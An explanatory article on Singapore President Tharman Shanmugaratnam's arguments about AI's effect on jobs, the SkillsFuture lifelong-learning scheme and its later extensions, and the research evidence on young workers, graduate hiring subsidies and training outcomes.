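# Tharman Shanmugaratnam on AI, jobs and lifelong learning

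## Tharman's career and the SkillsFuture training scheme

Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the President of Singapore, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will disrupt work on a new scale and that societies must invest in people's skills throughout their lives. In October 2026 he told finance ministers and central bankers in Bangkok that governments need to respond quickly to the fall in hiring of new graduates, as AsiaOne reported in *Don't fixate on one model* (2026). He draws on his experience with SkillsFuture, the national training programme he helped create as a minister in the mid-2010s.

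Tharman is his given name and Shanmugaratnam is his father's name, by Tamil custom. Singaporeans call him President Tharman. He worked as an economist at Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, before he entered politics in 2001. He was education minister from 2003 to 2008, finance minister from 2007 to 2015 and deputy prime minister from 2011 to 2019, and he became president in September 2023. He also co-chairs the World Bank Group's High-Level Advisory Council on Jobs (the jobs council), which advises the bank on creating jobs in developing countries.

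### The president's powers and the president's speeches

Singapore's president is head of state and does not run the government. The constitution requires him to follow the cabinet's advice on most matters. His main discretionary powers are to stop a government from spending reserves that earlier governments built up and to refuse certain senior public appointments. Ministers and Parliament decide training subsidies, school curricula, taxes and labour law, so Tharman cannot raise the SkillsFuture credit, even though he announced its first amount as finance minister.

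At a ceremony on October 28, 2026, for example, Tharman was the guest of honour and handed SkillsFuture awards to 14 workers and 28 employers. Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, announced the policy of extending the scheme to more courses, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *技能创前程进阶计划扩大范围 12月起新增140课程可用培训补助* (2026).

His limited role also makes his statements weaker evidence of what he thinks. When a new Parliament opens, the president reads an address that sets out the government's programme for the term, and members then debate it. Petir's *Protecting Singaporeans & Inclusive Growth* (2025), a summary on the ruling party's site, presents Tharman's address of September 5, 2025 as a rundown of the government's plans, which included more training for every part of the workforce. Given his history, Tharman may well agree with the training plans, but that part of the address records the policy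 of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's government.

Tharman makes his own arguments in lectures, interviews and panel discussions. *Working Visit by President Tharman Shanmugaratnam to the United States of America* (President's Office, 2025) lists several such occasions during his October 2025 visit to Washington, namely the Per Jacobsson Lecture, an International Monetary Fund debate and a meeting of the jobs council. Even there he speaks as a head of state who has to stay out of party politics, so his silence about a minister's scheme is weak evidence that he approves of it.

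### The problem SkillsFuture was meant to solve

Lifelong learning is education and training that people continue at intervals through adult life, including while employed. Reskilling is training for a different job or for work that has changed substantially. A bookkeeper who takes an evening course in new accounting software is engaged in lifelong learning, and if she trains as a nurse, she is also reskilling. Most countries organise education differently, in a way that ETHOS's *Realising a Lifelong Learning Nation* (2025), an essay in a Singapore civil service journal, compares to a single deposit that people make when young and that loses value afterwards.

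Singapore's pupils ranked in the top three in mathematics, science and reading in the 2012 PISA study, an international comparison of school systems. Tharman was concerned about the years after school, and about the weight that employers and society still gave to early examination results. He wanted "a meritocracy of skills, not a hierarchy of grades earned early in life", as Human Resources Online quoted him in 2015.

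Tharman gave several reasons for the programme in *Budget Speech 2015* (2015): the economy needed deeper skills, nobody could know what work they would be doing a decade or two after leaving school, and learning could bring people fulfilment even in old age. He did not mention AI in the part of the speech on SkillsFuture. So his case for lifelong learning came before his argument about AI, and rested at first on the general point that jobs change.

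Tharman said the number of continuing education places that people took up had already risen from 79,000 to 384,000 in seven years. He proposed a system that would cover everyone and that individuals could direct for themselves.

### What Tharman began in 2014–2016

The government set up the SkillsFuture Council in 2014 and made Tharman its chairman. He was also deputy prime minister and finance minister, so the person in charge of designing the programme also controlled the budget. He presented the plan to Parliament in his Budget statement on February 23, 2015, a date recorded in the Ministry of Finance's *Budget 2015* (2015). He expected public spending on continuing education and training to rise from about $600 million a year to an average of more than $1 billion a year until 2020. (All amounts here are in Singapore dollars.)

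The best-known part is the SkillsFuture Credit. Every citizen aged 25 or above received $500 from 2016 to spend on approved courses of their choice. The money does not expire, and recipients cannot withdraw it as cash. Tharman promised further top-ups at regular intervals, spaced out so that people would feel no pressure to spend at once and could save for a longer course, and so that the government would have time to develop courses that employers valued. In *DPM Tharman Shanmugaratnam at the Launch of the SkillsFuture Credit Inaugural Roadshow*, Tharman (2016) counted about 2.5 million recipients and 10,000 courses. If every recipient had spent the full amount, the first round would have cost about $1.25 billion.

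Course subsidies pay for more of the training than SkillsFuture Credit does, although they attract less attention. The state covers part of the cost of a course, and the learner can use the credit towards the rest. The 2015 Budget raised the subsidy for citizens aged 40 and above to at least 90% of training costs on courses funded by the education ministry or the Workforce Development Agency, then the training agency. Tharman justified the higher rate by pointing to what people give up to study mid-career. He also allowed people of any age to receive subsidies for several modular courses, so that they could train in stages around work and family.

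A separate set of measures involved employers. Under the Earn and Learn Programme, new graduates of the polytechnics and the Institute of Technical Education (ITE), which teaches vocational skills, would start work at a firm while studying for an industry qualification. The government supported both the trainee and the firm, and aimed eventually to cover up to one in three of these graduates. Small firms were a particular worry because many could not train anyone or plan which skills they would need. To help them, Tharman proposed a shared pool of industry mentors and plans for each key sector, which employers, unions and training institutions would draw up together by 2020.

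### What his successors added for workers over 40

In 2024, after Tharman had become president, Lawrence Wong, then finance minister, introduced the largest later addition to the scheme, the SkillsFuture Level-Up Programme for citizens aged 40 and above. The Ministry of Finance's *SkillsFuture Level-Up Programme* divides the programme into three measures.

The first is a further $4,000 of credit, which people already over 40 received in May 2024 and others receive in the year they turn 40. It does not expire, but it can be used only for courses that officials select for their employment prospects. The original $500 had a broader purpose, and in 2015 Tharman counted "developing a new interest" among the good reasons to take a course.

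The Level-Up Programme also allowed people over 40 to take a second subsidised full-time diploma. Previously, anyone who had already received state support for a diploma or degree could not get a subsidy for another.

The third measure, a training allowance, is the clearest break with the 2015 design. The mid-career subsidies of 2015 were designed with the knowledge that people give up time and earnings to study, but they only reduced the fee. Since March 2025, people who leave work for an approved full-time course can claim half of their average income over the latest 12 months. The Ministry of Education's *Enhancing Support for Mid-career Individuals under the SkillsFuture Level-up Programme* (2025) sets a minimum of $300 and a maximum of $3,000 a month, for up to 24 months in a lifetime. People who keep their jobs and study part-time receive a flat $300 a month, starting in March 2026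 according to Temasek Polytechnic's *investing in yourself*.

In his 2025 Budget speech, published on the Singapore Budget site, Wong said AI systems could write better code than many experts. He said their effect on particular jobs was hard to predict, and gave this uncertainty as a reason to invest heavily in lifelong learning.

Lianhe Zaobao reported that the number of people who had spent some of the mid-career credit grew from about 28,000 at the end of 2024 to about 80,000 by June 30, 2026, and that more than 11,000 had received the allowance by then. These figures don't show whether the training got anyone a better job.

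### How a 45-year-old pays for a course

In late 2026, a 45-year-old citizen who earns $5,000 a month and wants a part-time engineering degree would start on MySkillsFuture, the government's course portal, and check that the degree is on the list for the mid-career credit. If she has an occupation in mind but no course, she may get more help than earlier users did, because Puthucheary (2026), in *MOE Committee of Supply Debate 2026 Response*, promised a search by occupation, a chatbot for people unsure what they want, and direct enrolment with some training providers.

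Deductions then reduce the bill in stages. The fees below come from an example in Tharman's 2015 speech. A current degree will cost a different amount, but the order of the deductions is the same. The calculation assumes she has never used her credit.

| Stage | Left to pay |
|---|---|
| Total fee with the ordinary subsidy | $17,000 |
| Total fee with the higher subsidy for people aged 40 and above | $6,800 |
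| After the original $500 credit | $6,300 |
| After the $4,000 mid-career credit | $2,300 |

The higher subsidy cuts her fee by 60%, not 90%, because the state was already paying a large share. If the new rate was exactly 90%, the full cost of the degree was about $68,000, and the state's share rose from 75% to 90%. Seedly's *Ultimate Guide to SkillsFuture Singapore*, an unofficial guide, still gives the mid-career rate as up to 90% of course fees.

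She keeps her salary while she studies and can claim $300 a month for costs such as books and transport. The allowance stops after 24 months, for a total of $7,200, even if the degree takes longer.

If she studied full-time, her allowance would be $2,500 a month, or $60,000 over two years, against $120,000 in lost salary. The allowance is capped at $3,000 a month, so anyone who earns more than $6,000 a month gets back less than half their salary. The 24-month limit covers part-time and full-time study together, so each month she claims the $300 part-time allowance leaves her one fewer month at the full-time rate. A worker who expects to change occupation later has some reason to save those months.

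Lower-paid workers aged 30 and above have a separate scheme. The Ministry of Manpower's *Enhanced Workfare Skills Support Scheme to provide up to $18,000 per year* describes an allowance for longer courses taken from March 2026.

### Employers, AI courses and a new agency in 2026

Support for firms builds on the 2015 measures. The work-study route now includes an ITE diploma, introduced in 2018, for which employers hire and train the students. For groups starting from April 2026, the government raised its payment to the employer from $15,000 to $20,000 per trainee. It also began paying in instalments at set milestones because, Puthucheary explained, some firms never collected the full sum under the old reimbursement system. Singapore Budget's *Equipping Workers Throughout Life* lists a grant that covers up to 70% of the cost of redesigning jobs and a $10,000 credit for eligible companies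 from the second half of 2026. Small firms can also get free AI classes and advice from larger companies in their sector, a service that Puthucheary expected to reach about 2,000 employers over three years.

On July 1, 2026 the government merged SkillsFuture Singapore, which ran the training programme, with Workforce Singapore, which helped people find jobs. The new Skills and Workforce Development Agency is under the manpower ministry, and the education ministry shares oversight. The Ministry of Manpower's *Introduction of the Skills and Workforce Development Agency Bill* argues that a worker should be able to get career advice, training and job matching in one place, from an agency that holds data on both skills and vacancies. In a sense this is a return to the arrangement of 2015, when the Workforce Development Agency handled both tasks, before the government split them in 2016.

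Tan (2026) reports in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre* that the new agency, within weeks of its start, published a catalogue of more than 200 AI courses from about 30 training providers on September 16. The courses range from everyday use of AI at work to advanced skills for specialist jobs. Citizens aged 18 and above who attend one get six months of free access to a paid AI tool, such as ChatGPT Plus or Google AI Pro. People who do not know where to begin can take a 12-question quiz that places them at one of three levels and recommends courses, or visit a new centre that offers career guidance and help finding work.

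The extension that Lau announced in October took effect on December 1. It added about 140 courses to the mid-career list, for a total of about 7,700. The government agencies for finance, information technology, and the maritime and offshore industries back about 60 of the new courses, including a programme that combines intensive training with placement in a technology job. The other 80 or so lead to full national vocational qualifications. In March, Puthucheary had told Parliament to expect about 200 courses of that kind from the last quarter of the year.

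## Whether AI will replace workers or assist them

AI can both replace and assist a bookkeeper at a small accounting firm. She spends part of her day copying invoices into ledgers and matching them with payments. If software takes over these tasks, the effect is called displacement. The same software may also flag unusual transactions and draft reports, letting her serve more clients and advise them better. This effect, in which AI makes a worker more productive or more in demand, is called complementarity.

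The effect on bookkeepers as a group depends on how many clients want the service. Suppose a firm has 300 clients and each bookkeeper handles 10, so it employs 30 people. If AI lets each bookkeeper handle 15, the firm needs only 20. If lower fees then bring in another 150 clients, it needs 30 again, but it may not hire the same kind of person. New recruits often learn the trade by processing invoices, so if AI takes over that task, the occupation can become harder to enter while experienced bookkeepers do well.

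### The argument at Davos

Tharman (2025), in *Closing The Jobs Gap*, a talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2025, called AI a much more powerful driver of disruption than earlier technologies. His argument about displacement has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet say whether AI will displace more jobs than it complements.
2. In the short term there will probably be a lot of complementarity.
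3. In the long term AI will probably become more powerful and able to do a much broader range of human tasks.
4. If people keep developing their skills now, AI is less likely to replace them so broadly and more likely to complement them.

He concluded that countries should train people while they still have jobs, and should not wait 15 or 20 years to see what happens.

Many economists share the uncertainty in the first premise. The World Bank's *The Global Jobs Challenge* (2026) describes hundreds of millions of jobs as potentially vulnerable to AI, notes that past technologies tended to open up new work, and judges the net effect uncertain. Tharman's argument does not depend on a forecast of mass unemployment, because it treats training as a kind of insurance, which is worth having even if the loss never comes. But the value of that insurance depends largely on whether skills would still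 help people if AI became able to do most of their work.

### Whether training can change what AI replaces

AI companies determine what their models can do, and a bookkeeper in Singapore can't change that by taking a course. The course may help her move to work that AI can't do yet, or compete with other bookkeepers for the jobs that remain. Either way, training affects who copes with displacement but not which tasks AI takes over.

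At Davos, Tharman praised retraining programmes for coal workers in Germany, South Africa and South Korea as successes. The German state of Saarland retrained its miners for the car industry, and South Korea taught its miners to work on power lines. The programmes prepared miners for different jobs but did not save the mining jobs, and were not expected to.

The best reply is that a firm's use of AI depends on its staff as well as on the technology. An accounting firm can use AI to sell more advice if its bookkeepers can check the software's output and advise clients, but if they can only type in invoices, it will profit from AI mainly by employing fewer of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued more generally in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998) that when more workers have a skill, companies develop more tools that use it, because the market for those tools is larger.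 Singapore is too small a market to influence AI developers much in this way, but its firms can still choose among the available tools.

This reply works only while a person with AI does better than AI alone. If AI could do the bookkeeper's whole job more cheaply, a firm that kept her would risk losing clients to a rival that did not. Tharman claimed only that skills would "reduce the prospect" of broad replacement, which is reasonable while people still add something. He did not say how long he expected that to last.

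The period in which AI assists workers before replacing them may be short in some occupations. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models complete half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 METR reported that models were improving rapidly.

If that continues, AI could learn to do a task without a programmer's help in the time she takes to finish a two-year course. However, the tasks are mostly in software, and a 50% success rate is too low for much commercial work. METR's result therefore gives programmers more cause for concern than it gives nurses. It also measures what models can do in tests, and firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so jobs may change more slowly than test results.

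### How Tharman's emphasis moved

At Davos in 2025, Tharman spent much of his talk on schools and universities, including graduates who cannot find jobs that match their skills. His remarks on AI were about people in mid-career and workers who lose their jobs to trade or automation. In October, he also connected AI with the difficulty of finding a first job. He said in *An Era of Possibility* (2025), his lecture at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that entry-level hiring was falling in the occupations most exposed to AI. He added that the weak market for graduates might partly reflect cutbacks after a post-pandemic hiring boom.

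In January 2026 he emphasised a different group, white-collar workers. Interviewed at Davos for *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder* (2026), he said Singapore would have to invest in this "large middle layer of the workforce". He wanted them to be able to work with AI, find roles complementary to it, or meet growing demand in fields such as healthcare. Healthcare would be a new occupation for many office workers, so this plan relies partly on people moving to jobs less exposed to AI.

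In *Overcoming Today's Odds*, a speech in Rome in March 2026, Tharman said it was too early to know whether AI would displace more jobs than it supported or created, particularly in rich countries. He was more pessimistic about many poorer countries, because their advantage tends to lie in routine tasks that AI and robots will increasingly take over, both in offices and in factories that make simple consumer goods.

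Tharman used his strongest language in Bangkok on October 12, 2026. *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads* (Tham, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI was not a one-off shock but "a whole new era". He wanted governments to make support for first jobs a lasting policy, having previously used it in crises. He also warned of a K-shaped economy, in which some people's fortunes rise while others' fall. In his version, automation displaces the broad middle of the workforce.

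Some of this change reflects his audiences, since the Rome conference was about jobs in developing countries and the January interviewer asked about Singapore. But his claim about first jobs also became stronger. In 2025 he described a decline in the occupations most exposed to AI and suggested a second possible cause. In Bangkok, according to AsiaOne, he said the decline was clearest in technology companies but was "becoming clear across the board in the US and elsewhere".

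### The evidence on young workers

The best-known evidence that AI affects employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, first released in August 2025. They used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment across age groups. To separate the effect of AI from that of a firm's general troubles, they also compared workers within the same firm.

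Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers in that age group fell by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and employment held up better where they use it to help with their work.

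That last result somewhat supports the idea that how firms use AI matters as well as what it can do, though the study did not test whether training changes how they use it. The pattern also differs from Tharman's K-shaped economy, since he warned about the middle of the workforce and the study found a split between beginners and experienced people in the same occupation.

Comparing workers within a firm controls for shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not for those that fall mainly on new recruits, such as a decision to stop hiring after hiring too many people in 2021. The researchers found similar results when they left out computer occupations, which makes a slump confined to technology a less likely explanation.

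In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale University, October 2025), Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee found little sign of disruption across the American workforce. They used the government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and compared this with the years when personal computers and the internet spread. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the early internet years, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT appeared. The share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI was stable.

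Both findings can be true. People aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so even a steep fall in their employment would barely change the national mix. Together, the studies support what Tharman said in October 2025 better than his statement that the decline was becoming clear across the board. But their data end in summer 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so they cannot rule out a wider effect in 2026.

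International figures on youth unemployment do not separate the effect of AI from other causes. The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) put global youth unemployment at 12.4% in 2025, or 67 million people, with some of the sharpest rises in richer economies. The Global Donor Platform for Rural Development's *Global Employment Trends for Youth 2026* (2026), a summary of the ILO's report, lists slow growth, weak job creation and geopolitical tension as causes alongside technology. UN News' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026) reports that 6.1% of workers aged 15 to 29 are in occupations the ILO considers highly exposed to AI, mostly clerical and administrative work. This figure measures the share of jobs AI could change, and some of those jobs may improve.

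### American graduates and their wage premium

In Bangkok, Tharman also said that demand for graduates in the United States had fallen for the first time in a century, and that their wage premium, the extra pay they earn compared with people who have no degree, had gone down significantly. AsiaOne's report does not include a dataset, the size of either decline or when it began.

The claim about demand is hard to check because economists can't observe demand for graduates directly. They infer it from the premium and the number of graduates relative to other workers. When the premium falls, demand has probably weakened if the number of graduates has barely changed, but if the number has risen quickly, demand may still have grown, only more slowly than supply. The "first time in a century" claim therefore comes from a model, and it depends on the model's assumption about how easily employers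 can replace graduates with other workers.

The premium is easier to follow. It rose steeply in the 1980s and 1990s and roughly levelled off after about 2000, long before firms had AI that could write a report. AI could still be partly responsible for a recent fall, but anyone who argues this has to explain why the premium had stopped growing two decades earlier. The claim that graduates' advantage is no longer growing as it once did is well supported, but the Bangkok reports don't provide enough evidence that demand has seen a historic fall or that AI is the cause.

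### The gap of 800 million jobs

Tharman often cites a shortfall of 800 million jobs in developing countries. At Davos he explained that 1.2 billion people would enter the workforce in the next 10 years, and their economies would produce about 400 million jobs. The shortfall is the difference between those two numbers, not a forecast of jobs that AI will destroy.

The 1.2 billion is the number of young people who will reach working age between 2025 and 2035. The count is based on population data and comes from *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and Stamm, 2026), a World Bank note that preceded the full report of the same name. About 330 million of these young people live in Sub-Saharan Africa, and about 280 million each live in South Asia and in East Asia and the Pacific. Working age starts at 15, so nearly all of them had been born by 2020.

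The figure of 400 million jobs is much less certain, and speakers give different periods for it. Tharman uses a decade. Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank Group, wrote of 10 to 15 years on the World Bank's blog and, according to the Istana's *President Tharman Shanmugaratnam Fireside Chat at the High Level Advisory Council*, spoke of 15 years at the launch of the jobs council. GovInsider's *Job creation should be a priority for all, says World Bank* (2026) gives 400 to 600 million jobs over 15 years. Creating 400 million jobs means 40 million a year over a decade, but only about 27 million a year over 15 years. If 600 million jobs are created, the gap shrinks to 600 million.

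Many of the 800 million would not be looking for work. The Center for Global Development's *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs* gives the World Bank's illustrative figures for 2035. Of the 1.2 billion, just over 400 million would be in work, about 300 million would be neither working nor studying, and about 500 million would still be in education or training. If Tharman's 400 million jobs are the same estimate, more than half of his 800 million would be students, many of them teenagers. He overstated the problem when he told the Davos audience that the 800 million would end up in informal work, underemployed or unemployed.

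The 300 million is a better measure of it, and is still very large. The World Bank counted about 240 million young people in that position in 2025, so its projection implies a rise of roughly 60 million. Even this figure leaves out people with poor jobs, because statisticians generally count someone who sells goods on the street or works a family plot as employed.

AI plays a small part in these figures. The World Bank lists it as one source of uncertainty, along with weak investment, slower trade growth and government debt. The bank also gives evidence for Tharman's point in Bangkok that economic growth alone will not provide enough good jobs. In developing economies, an extra percentage point of growth goes with only 0.2 points of extra employment growth in the short term, half the figure for rich countries. This estimate is based on past growth, and the bank connects the weak link with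 informal work, poverty and mismatched skills. Tharman predicts that AI will widen the divergence between growth and jobs if governments are passive.

### Small AI in poorer countries

Tharman and Banga also argue that AI can help workers in poorer countries if it is "small AI", meaning affordable tools built for local languages and equipment. Banga's example in Bangkok was a platform for small farmers in India, which his organisation is helping to build with Google. Tham reports that a farmer who cannot read could point a phone at a diseased plant and get the right insecticide without knowing the name of the disease. The platform would also connect farmers with seeds, credit, crop insurance and buyers. Chrimes and colleagues describe similar uses, such as advice on fertiliser and on when to plant.

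The app clearly complements human work. Most small farmers have no agricultural adviser for it to replace, so it gives them knowledge they would otherwise lack. Tharman similarly argues that AI lets very small firms reach customers and find expertise at lower cost. In Bangkok he pointed to the Chinese province of Zhejiang, where an alliance gives one-person companies shared access to computing power, AI models and professional services. He hopes some of these companies will go on to hire workers.

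The case that small AI will raise incomes is stronger than the case that it will create jobs. A farmer who loses less of her crop earns more, but she already had work. New jobs would have to come from later work, such as processing and transporting a larger harvest, and neither man has published an estimate of how many there would be. The tools also need electricity and a network, and nearly 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity.

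For now, AI is most likely to help workers who already have an advantage. In South Asia, only 15% of workers have jobs that AI strongly complements, and they tend to be experienced and highly educated, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. Many of the rest do farm or manual work that AI is unlikely to replace soon. Some of them could benefit from an app that diagnoses crop problems, though not from office software.

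## Education and retraining through working life

### Why Tharman would not leave training to the market

Tharman's case for public spending on skills starts from his claim, in an October 2025 lecture at the IMF, that there is "no efficient market for human capital". He meant that firms and individuals acting alone will not develop enough skills, renew them often enough or match them well to employers' needs. He did not explain in the lecture why the market fails, but economists have a standard explanation.

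Suppose an accounting firm spends $10,000 teaching a bookkeeper data analysis, and she then produces $8,000 a year more. Over three years the training brings in $24,000, more than twice what it cost. But as soon as she finishes, a rival that spent nothing on her can offer a raise of $7,000. If her employer lets her go, it loses the $10,000. If it matches the offer, it keeps only $1,000 a year of the gain and is still $7,000 down after three years. A manager who expects this will avoid paying for the course, or will choose training in the firm's own software, which is no use to a rival.

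The economist Gary Becker pointed out in *Human Capital* (1964) that workers should be willing to pay for training that raises their own wages. But they often can't, because banks rarely lend against future wages, and they may not know which course would earn them more. The economist Chua Yeow Hwee describes this second problem in The Straits Times' *There are many SkillsFuture courses out there* (2026). His example is a marketing executive who wants to move to a global bank. The executive can easily find courses in prompt engineering, advertising and data analytics, but can't tell which would help him get hired.

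Tharman wants public systems that show workers which skills are in demand, direct them to training and match them with employers. He said no country had quite achieved this. Besides Singapore, he cited Harambee, a South African non-profit that he credited with helping 1.22 million young people.

Firms may lose fewer trained workers than the theory suggests. The Economic Survey of Singapore (2021) estimated that when firms sponsored training for an extra 10 percentage points of their local staff, labour productivity rose by 2.2% on average over two years, and the share of local staff who stayed rose by 0.6 percentage points in the year of training. The retention estimate doesn't cover later years, when the trained workers would have had more chance to leave.

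Market failure is a good reason for governments to consider paying for training, but officials can pick the wrong courses. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on what each kind of training achieves.

### More work within education

At Davos in 2025, Tharman argued that most countries had expanded higher education by giving large numbers of students an academic model designed for a few. He blamed the neglect of technical skills for the mismatch between graduates and jobs. He wants applied learning, meaning education built around practical work, to lead to the highest levels of expertise. He also argued that traditional universities are not the only places to gain breadth and soft skills, since people learn teamwork and how to handle surprises in technical settings too.

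In Bangkok in October 2026, he called for "more bursts of work as part of education", AsiaOne reported. These could be internships or a dual model, in which students spend long periods in a firm. Either would give students some of the experience that entry-level jobs used to provide. But he also asked for "humility in education planning" and told the officials not to fixate on one model, because some fields need deep expertise and others need exposure to several disciplines.

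Singapore's work-study diploma for ITE graduates grew from 100 trainees in 2018 to 1,600 in 2025. Puthucheary said about 9 in 10 graduates found full-time work, with a median starting salary of $2,975 for the 2024 group, compared with $2,000 initially. About 7 in 10 stayed with the employer that trained them. The government's payment of up to $20,000 per trainee covers part of a firm's risk that trainees will leave. These results have no comparison group, so some graduates might have done as well without the diploma.

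The evidence is better for two related work-study programmes. The trade ministry's *Impact of SkillsFuture Work-Study Programme on Wage Outcomes of Participants* (2024) compares participants with polytechnic and ITE graduates who went straight into work. The education ministry put the resulting wage premium at about 6% to 11% in *Reporting CET Employment Outcomes* (2025), an answer to Parliament. Participants also gained a higher qualification, so the premium does not show how much the time at work contributed.

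Applied education may be a disadvantage later in life. Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared 11 countries in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017). They found that people with vocational education were more likely to have jobs when young than those with general education, but less likely when older. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems. The researchers attribute it to specific skills, which help people start work but then go out of date. If AI makes skills go out of date sooner, people with applied education will have even more need of the later retraining that Tharman also recommends.

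### Paying firms to hire graduates

Tham reports that Tharman wants lasting incentives for firms to hire graduates. Tharman's reason is that people who wait a year for a first job lose skills, "intangible aptitudes" and trust in the future, and must then compete with the next year's graduates.

Research on recessions supports his concern. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. They recovered partly by moving to better employers, which would be harder if AI permanently removed entry-level jobs.

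A hiring subsidy makes a graduate cheaper to employ while she is still learning and produces little. Tharman did not say how large it should be or how long it should last. In May, Gerald Giam, a member of Parliament for the opposition Workers' Party, had made a more detailed proposal in *National AI Equity Fund* (Giam, 2026). He suggested that the state pay half the salary of citizens entering AI-augmented roles for six months, capped at the median wage. Employers would also receive money for the time senior staff spent mentoring. Khattar (2026), in *Parliament discusses way to help young Singaporeans secure stable first jobs*, reports that in August the Workers' Party called for more paid apprenticeships and the government stressed its own plans for work-based pathways.

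The main risk is that the government pays for hires that firms would have made anyway. If a firm planned to take eight graduates and a subsidy of $10,000 per graduate persuades it to take ten, the government spends $100,000 to create two jobs, or $50,000 per job.

Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon studied a French hiring credit in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (2019). During the 2009 recession, France cut the payroll charges that firms with fewer than ten employees paid on new low-wage workers. Employment rose, but wages did not. Using a model to compare other designs, the researchers concluded that the credit worked largely because it was temporary, came as a surprise and applied to jobs whose wages could not easily adjust. They estimated that a permanent credit for jobs with flexible wages would have cost much more per job created.

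This is a serious problem for Tharman's proposal, because he wants the support to last and graduate salaries are usually more flexible than pay near the French minimum wage. A permanent subsidy could still be worthwhile if a first job teaches skills that benefit a graduate for decades, but a government would need to measure those benefits before it could justify the higher cost.

### Training people who still have jobs

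At Davos, Tharman named Denmark and Singapore as countries that seriously invest in people while they still have jobs. The idea is that an employed bookkeeper can learn a new skill and use it at work, or prepare to change jobs, before she has to compete with others who have been laid off.

SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026) counts 606,000 people in SkillsFuture-supported training in 2025, up from 555,000 in 2024. Puthucheary gave the 2015 figure as 370,000. Part of the 2025 rise came from people rushing to use a one-off credit top-up that expired that December. The number of employers sending staff for training fell from 24,000 to 23,000 over the year but was still almost double the 2015 level.

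Attendance doesn't show whether people finished a course or benefited from it. The agency's release has no overall completion rate. In its survey, 73% of respondents agreed to a large extent that training had improved their work, but people who have spent time on a course may judge it favourably.

Evaluations that compare trainees with similar people are more useful. The Economic Survey of Singapore covered national vocational qualifications in 2018, and its 2024 edition covered courses for adults who already had a diploma. In *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme*, also published in the Survey, manpower ministry economists Zhang Xuyao and Juliana Ng studied a scheme that subsidises firms to hire and retrain people.

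| Training | Result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Short vocational modules | Wages 0.8% higher in the following year; jobless trainees 3.5 points likelier to work | Yes |
| Full vocational qualifications | Wages 5.8% higher in the following year; jobless trainees 2.6 points likelier to work | Yes |
| Post-diploma courses for adults | Wages 4.6% to 10.8% higher | Yes |
| Career Conversion Programme | Wages 2.5% higher in the first year, then 5.8% to 6.5% higher for four years | Yes |
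| SkillsFuture Career Transition Programme | 51% of 15,000 people who completed it found new roles or employment within six months | No |

For someone who earns $5,000 a month, a gain of 0.8% is $40 a month and a gain of 5.8% is $290. The longer qualifications therefore look much more valuable, though they also take more time and public money.

Government economists did most of this work, and they could match people only on recorded facts such as age and past wages. Trainees may be more ambitious than the comparison group, which would make the estimates too high. Zhang and Ng also left out participants who stayed less than three months with the firm that hired them, which probably makes the conversion scheme look better than it was.

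Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning (IAL, 2025) was less encouraging. It concluded that structured training alone does not significantly raise wages, and that its effect depends on people's education and the skills their jobs demand. This fits the small gain from short modules better than the larger gains from full qualifications. IAL used surveys from 2017 and 2021, before the government introduced the $4,000 mid-career credit.

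The education ministry argues that wages do not reflect some benefits of training. A course may help a worker keep a job she would otherwise have lost, or a mechanic may learn to maintain electric cars before customers bring many in. That is a fair point, but these benefits should eventually appear in employment records, which researchers can also compare.

The workers who gain most from training may be less likely to receive it. Zhang and Ng found larger wage gains for participants over 40 and for those outside professional, managerial and technical jobs. Osman (2026), in *AI disruption drives push for lifelong learning among Singapore workers*, cites official data from 2022 showing that workers outside those jobs were less likely to receive structured training from employers. Osman, who works for Singapore's trade union federation, adds that older and less educated workers often find it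 daunting to return to training.

### Fraud and courses of little value

SkillsFuture also had problems with fraud. In early 2017 the agency found that about 4,400 people had falsely claimed a total of $2.2 million in training credit. Later that year it uncovered a criminal group that had used nine companies and forged documents to claim almost $40 million in course subsidies. The agency then tightened its checks. The case exposed weak control of payments, but it is little evidence of how good or bad the genuine courses were.

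In May 2026, Giam criticised genuine courses, saying that reskilling efforts often fell into a "trap of low-utility external training programmes", which enriched providers and gave workers certificates with little value in an economy changed by AI. He declared that he owns a company selling software to training providers. He presented no data on how common such courses are, though the 0.8% return on short modules gives his argument some support. The results for full qualifications suggest that he is wrong about longer programmes, at least those taken before the recent advances in AI.

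He proposes training people on the job instead, with visiting experts helping small firms plan it. Chua agrees that employers know best how staff will use a skill, but adds that firms put their own needs first. People changing occupation, Chua also notes, often need new skills before anyone will hire them. External courses are therefore hard to replace for the workers most at risk.

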